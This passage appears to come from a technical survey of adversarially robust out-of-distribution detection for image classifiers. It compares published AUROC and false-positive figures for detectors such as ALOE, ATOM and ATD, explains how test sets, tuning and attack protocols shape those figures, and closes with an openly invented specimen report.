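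GOOD₈₀ has an attacked AUROC at 8/255 of 51.6% on CIFAR-100, 74.3% on house numbers, 90.2% on classrooms and 87.8% on smooth noise, an average of 76%. These figures may be too high, since the flat regions around outliers make GOOD hard to attack. GOOD₈₀'s accuracy of 87.39% is poor for an ordinary classifier but about the same as the 87.35% of an adversarially trained classifier that Meinke and colleagues also tested.

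The comparison is also unequal because ATD was trained at 8/255 and the certified detectors at 0.01. Strong guarantees are possible close to the larger budget. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers as inliers and trained at 0.03, almost 8/255, GOOD₁₀₀ had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 and 98.1% against CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 96.3%. But house numbers look very different from other photographs. CIFAR-10 is harder because its inliers resemble many of the auxiliary outliers, which leaves less room for a margin between them.

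The two approaches can be combined. Meinke and colleagues attached ProoD's discriminator to the adversarially trained classifier without retraining either. At a budget of 0.01 with house numbers as outliers, the AUROC under attack rose slightly, from 84.0% to 84.5%, and the guaranteed AUROC rose from zero to 17.9%. The combined detector's true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 17.9% and 84.5%.

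## Choosing test sets and comparing published figures

A detector's error rate under attack depends on the outlier set used to test it. With the same network, attack and perturbation budget, changing the outlier set can move the error rate by 30 percentage points or more. Most papers average over several sets, which hides this variation.

### One detector, nine outlier sets

Azizmalayeri and colleagues list AUROC separately for each outlier set in their 2022 retest. The figures below are for attacks on both inliers and outliers at 8/255. ALOE uses MSP as its score, HAT and OSAD use OpenMax, and ATD uses its own discriminator.

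| Outlier set | ALOE | HAT | OSAD | ATD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.7% | 45.2% | 55.3% | 90.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 21.6% | 40.6% | 19.3% | 47.0% |
| Places365 | 22.8% | 43.8% | 21.2% | 60.7% |
| LSUN | 51.6% | 45.8% | 20.7% | 69.0% |
| iSUN | 50.4% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 66.8% |
| Birds | 21.8% | 32.0% | 19.1% | 69.0% |
| Flowers | 19.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% | 93.7% |
| COIL-100 | 19.3% | 36.7% | 18.7% | 58.1% |
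| Average of these eight | 28.7% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100, not in the average | 17.0% | 36.8% | 18.1% | 38.0% |

ALOE averages 28.7%, but it scores about 50% on LSUN and iSUN and about 20% on every other set. Without those two sets, its average would be 21.3%. Among the three older defences, ALOE is best on LSUN and iSUN, OSAD on handwritten digits, and HAT on the rest. A team that tested only on LSUN and iSUN could have reported in good faith that ALOE was the strongest of the three.

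ATD leads on every set, but its results range from 93.7% on flowers to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Its two worst results are on the near outliers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the average includes only Tiny ImageNet. For readers who expect unfamiliar objects photographed much like the familiar ones, the 38% to 47% range on these two sets is a better guide than the average.

The Birds set consists of photographs of 200 bird species, but "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so a detector that accepts a sparrow has arguably made no mistake. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat these pictures as near outliers that a detector should reject. On clean images, their vision transformer with the relative Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 76.0% on Birds and at least 95.2% on each of the other seven sets, as one would expect from a network that recognises birds. Leaving Birds out raises the transformer's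 clean average from 95.1% to 97.8% but barely changes ATD's average under attack.

### Training outliers that resemble the test outliers

A detector trained on auxiliary outliers may do well on a test set because the outliers resemble the test images. Removing the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images does not prevent this, because the remaining images include many kitchens, churches and fabrics, and so do the test sets.

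The ATOM paper has the best evidence of how much the auxiliary images matter. Chen and colleagues trained a DenseNet with plain outlier exposure and attacked the test outliers at 8/255. Changing only the auxiliary set, from Tiny Images to random crops from a downsampled ImageNet, raised AUROC from 0.34% to 43.88%, although FPR95 on clean outliers worsened from 3.66% to 9.70%. Results listed under "outlier exposure" in two papers may therefore come from very different detectors.

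One possible reason for the jump is that the ImageNet crops resemble some of the test images. The test set LSUN (crop) consists of patches cut at random from larger photographs, and the team made the ImageNet crops in much the same way. Their averages over six test sets are not enough to confirm this. Confirming it would require comparing the results on LSUN (crop) with those on LSUN (resize), which contains the same photographs shrunk to size.

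Tiny Images is no longer an option for new work. The MIT researchers who built it took it offline in June 2020, after others found slurs among its category names and offensive pictures filed under them. It held 80 million pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, which were impractical to check by hand, so the researchers withdrew the whole collection and asked people to delete their copies. CIFAR-10 remains in use, but ALOE and ATOM both relied on Tiny Images for their main CIFAR-10 results.

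A team that respects the request can't retrain either method as published. It can still test networks whose weights are public, as Meinke and colleagues did with ATOM and ACET, because an attack needs only the weights and the test images. Retraining with other outliers produces a new detector, which should have its own label, such as "ALOE with ImageNet crops". ATOM still outperformed ACET after such a change, but the error rates of both changed too much for the original figures to apply to the retrained versions.

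### Tuning on held-out outliers

Most detectors have settings that someone must choose, and choosing them on the test outliers makes the results look better than they would on new ones. When Chen and colleagues chose ATOM's $q$, the share of hardest outliers to skip, on held-out Tiny Images, they picked the value with the lowest average false positive rate over four conditions: clean images, common corruptions such as blur, attacks at 8/255, and corruptions followed by an attack. Here are the rates for the attack alone:

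| Share skipped, $q$ | Held-out Tiny Images | The six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.08% | 36.80% |
| 0.125 (chosen) | 5.42% | 20.55% |
| 0.25 | 19.28% | 24.93% |
| 0.5 | 9.80% | 22.39% |
| 0.75 | 13.40% | 21.87% |

The setting that did best on the held-out images also did best on the test sets, and the five settings ranked in nearly the same order on both. However, the best setting's lead over $q = 0.75$ shrank from 8 points on the held-out images to just over 1 on the test sets. Validation outliers from the training source seem good enough for choosing settings, but their error rates are not reliable forecasts of test error rates.

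The same paper suggests how much a less careful team could improve its published figures by tuning on the test sets. The team fixed the weight of the outlier loss at $\lambda = 1$ "for simplicity" and then reported results for other values. With $\lambda = 2$, the false positive rate under attack on the test outliers was 14.01%, against 20.55% with $\lambda = 1$.

Some older detectors need tuning too, and papers tune them differently. In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues chose the size of ODIN's image adjustment using random noise. In the ATOM paper, they used 1,000 auxiliary outliers and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ODIN's clean FPR95 was 25.76% in the ALOE paper and 21.65% in the ATOM paper, with the same type of network and the same six outlier sets. MSP, which has nothing to tune, changed less, from 51.67% to 50.54%.

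A validation set in one study can become a test set in a later one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used SVHN to select ATD's discriminator, and Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis later used it as one of five test sets when they compared ATD with AROS. If the later team also selected ATD's discriminator on SVHN, ATD had a small advantage on that test set.

### Protocols from 2020 to 2026

The main studies differ in almost every condition that affects an error rate.

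| Study | Test budget | PGD steps | Images attacked | Threshold | Metrics | Outlier sets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ALOE, 2020 | 1/255, also 2 to 4 | 10 | both at once | probably recalibrated | FPR95, detection error, AUROC | SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN in two versions, iSUN | DenseNet |
| Chen and colleagues, ATOM, 2020 | 8/255 | 40 | outliers | clean inliers | FPR95, AUROC | the same six | DenseNet, WideResNet |
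| Meinke and colleagues, 2021 | 0.01, also 8/255 for AUROC | 500, plus other attacks | outliers | clean inliers | FPR95 and AUROC, attacked and guaranteed | CIFAR-100, SVHN, classrooms, smooth noise | ResNet-18 with a small discriminator |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2022 | 4/255, 8/255 | 10, or 100 for ATD and ATOM | each group, then both | none needed | AUROC | the eight sets above, and CIFAR-100 | varies by defence |
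| Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis, 2025 | 8/255 | 1,000, ten starts | both at once | accepts 95% of inliers | AUROC, FPR95 for two sets | CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN | robust classifier with a stability layer |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 8/255 | 10, plus other attacks | both at once | accepts 95% of inliers | FPR95, AUROC | six sets | network with two curved feature spaces |
| Stoica and colleagues, 2026 | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 40 | one group at a time | recalibrated | FPR95, AUROC | the six OpenOOD sets | ResNet-18, three training runs |

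The ATOM paper and the 2026 benchmark are the closest match. Both report the same kind of FPR95 on attacked outliers, with the same perturbation budget and number of attack steps, although their threshold rules differ. They share three outlier sets (SVHN, Textures and Places365) and an undefended baseline, MSP. Comparing baselines first is an easy check on any such pair. MSP accepts 100.00% of attacked outliers in the ATOM paper and 99.99% in the benchmark, so on this metric the two tests are about equally hard for a detector with no defence.

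The figures of 20.55% for ATOM and 81.99% for ROSS with fDBD don't establish that ATOM is far more robust. Almost any attack succeeds against an undefended network, so the baseline check can reveal a broken test but can't confirm that a test is strong. It therefore doesn't show whether 40 steps are enough against a detector trained to resist PGD, and ATOM did much worse when Meinke and colleagues attacked it harder.

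Results within one study are usually safer to compare, but there are exceptions. OpenGAN's designers run their network in training mode, where an image's score depends partly on the other images in its batch. If a batch contains only outliers, this leaks information about them. In their retest, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran OpenGAN in training mode, as its designers instructed, but ran ATD in test mode, so OpenGAN's figures may be somewhat too high.

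### How ALOE went from 91% to 29%

ALOE has an AUROC under attack of 91.3% in its own paper and 28.7% in the retest. Both tests attack inliers and outliers, score them with MSP, and use ten steps from one random start. Nearly everything else differs:

| Condition | ALOE paper | 2022 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the test | 1/255 | 8/255 |
| Budget in training | 1/255 | 8/255 |
| Attack follows | substitute losses on the softmax output | the detection score |
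| Size of each step | one grey level | two grey levels |
| Outlier sets | six, of which four show scenes | eight, of which three show scenes |
| Auxiliary outliers | Tiny Images | not stated for ALOE; Food-101 for ATD |
| Network | DenseNet | not stated for ALOE |
| AUROC, clean | 98.3% | 84.3% |
| AUROC, both attacked | 91.3% | 28.7% |

Both papers also report results at 4/255, so the 63-point fall can be split into three steps. In the ALOE paper, raising the test budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowers AUROC from 91.3% to 75.5%. In the retest, AUROC at 4/255 is 37.3%, and doubling the budget lowers it by another 9 points. The larger budget explains only part of the fall, because the largest step, 38 points, is between the two papers' results at the same budget.

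Two simpler training methods, ADV (called AT in the retest) and AOE, appear in both papers and help to explain that step. With MSP as the score and both groups attacked at 4/255:

| Training | ALOE paper | 2022 retest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked inliers only (ADV) | 48.0% | 39.4% | 8.6 |
| Attacked inliers, clean outliers (AOE) | 59.2% | 51.4% | 7.8 |
| Attacked inliers, attacked outliers (ALOE) | 75.5% | 37.3% | 38.2 |

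The first two methods lose 8 or 9 points between the papers, which is a fair estimate of how much the new attack, outlier sets and networks lower scores in general. The other 30 points or so of ALOE's loss are specific to ALOE, which drops from first place to last.

Some of those 30 points come from the mix of test sets. Four of the six sets in the ALOE paper are Places365, iSUN, and two versions of LSUN, and ALOE does unusually well on iSUN and LSUN. Averaging the retest's figures for these sets, with LSUN counted twice, raises ALOE's score at 8/255 from 28.7% to 44.1%. It also raises clean AUROC from 84.3% to 95.2%, so most of the gap between the two clean baselines may come from the choice of test sets rather than how well either team trained the network. This correction is rough because the retest has no results for textures and uses house numbers only for validation.

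The remainder probably comes from ALOE's training on attacked outliers. The retest trained at 8/255, twice the budget of this test, and may have used different auxiliary images. Either difference could matter a good deal, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. A retest of the original weights on the original six sets at 8/255 would have shown how much of the 91% was due to the small budget.

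### Sampling error and training runs

A test set is a sample, so every measured rate has some error. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±0.98 points on 10,000 images and ±1.3 points on the 5,640 images of Textures. At a rate of 5% on 10,000 images, it is ±0.4 points. The standard error of AUROC is at most that of an equal rate measured on the smaller of the two groups. Fort's main test of large pretrained networks used 128 attacked outliers, so its margin of error can be almost ±9 points.

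FPR95 has a second source of error because its threshold is also estimated from a sample. If the threshold is set using 10,000 inliers, the true share of inliers below it could be anywhere from about 4.6% to 5.4%. In the earlier example with normal distributions, where the attacked outliers have an FPR of 36%, this uncertainty moves the FPR by 1.6 points either way. That is more than the 0.9 points from sampling the outliers, and the two errors combined come to about 1.8 points.

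Detectors also vary between training runs, because each run starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. The ALOE and ATOM papers each report a single run of an ordinary DenseNet scored with MSP on the same six test sets. Their clean FPR95 figures differ by 1.1 points, though some of that gap may come from their different learning-rate schedules. Adversarial training is less predictable, and Meinke and colleagues found that ATOM and ACET sometimes end up with almost no robustness.

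Stoica and colleagues average over three training runs and print only the mean in their main results. If the three runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for their mean extends 7.5 points either way, and with five runs it would still extend 3.7. Results vary far more across outlier sets. ATD's eight results in the retest have a standard deviation of 16 points, so the second decimal place of their average means very little.

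### Shared benchmarks

RobustBench, a common standard for classification, publicly ranks classifiers by how often they label attacked images correctly. OpenOOD fixes the outlier sets for detection and supplies trained networks. As published, neither benchmark tests detectors on inliers or outliers perturbed to change the detection score. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues used networks and outlier sets from OpenOOD but their own PGD attack, which suggests that no shared attack was in common use by then.

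Every team with a marked method in the protocol table could make its results easier to check by releasing the attacked images along with its code. Anyone could then confirm a successful attack with one forward pass through the published weights, and later evaluators could start from those images to search for stronger adversarial examples. A set of 10,000 images takes about 123 megabytes at full precision.

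### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented detector. It has the entries a reader would need to compare it with another one.

- Network: ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, five training runs.
- Auxiliary outliers: ImageNet crops, without the categories that appear in the test sets.
- Validation outliers: Textures, used to choose the settings and left out of the test.
- Threshold: 1.355, set on 5,000 clean inliers held out from training, and the same in every column.
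- Attack: PGD on the full detection score, 100 steps from five starts, then a search without gradients. Inliers and outliers are attacked in separate tests.
- Test images: 10,000 in each set.

| Error at the fixed threshold | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 13% | no certificate | 44% | no certificate |
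| FPR, CIFAR-100 | 44% | 63% | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| FPR, Places365 | 10% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 96% |
| FPR, SVHN | 3% | 7% | 17% | 32% | 85% |

The figures come from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Inlier scores have a mean of 3, and the three outlier sets have means of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.6. The attack moves every score by 0.5 at 2/255 and by 1.5 at 8/255, and the certificate rules out rises of more than 1 and 3. For Places365 under attack at 8/255, for example,

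$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(1.355 - 0.1 - 1.5) = 1 - \Phi(-0.245) \approx 60\%$$

The true worst-case FPR for Places365 at 2/255 lies between 23% and 40%. At 8/255 the average attacked FPR over the three sets would be 61%, which is close to the figure for Places365 but far from those for the other two. Whole percentages are precise enough given the sampling error. A full report would also include the spread between the five runs.

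No study in the protocol table fills in all of these rows. Meinke and colleagues come closest on false positives, with clean, attacked and guaranteed rates for four outlier sets at a budget of 0.01, but they never attack the inliers. Stoica and colleagues attack both inliers and outliers at three budgets. Their results for attacked outliers would fit in the FPR rows, but their recalibrated threshold holds the FNR at 5%, so the results for attacked inliers would not fit in the FNR row. To fill that row, they would only need to keep the threshold set on clean inliers and count how many attacked inliers fall below it.
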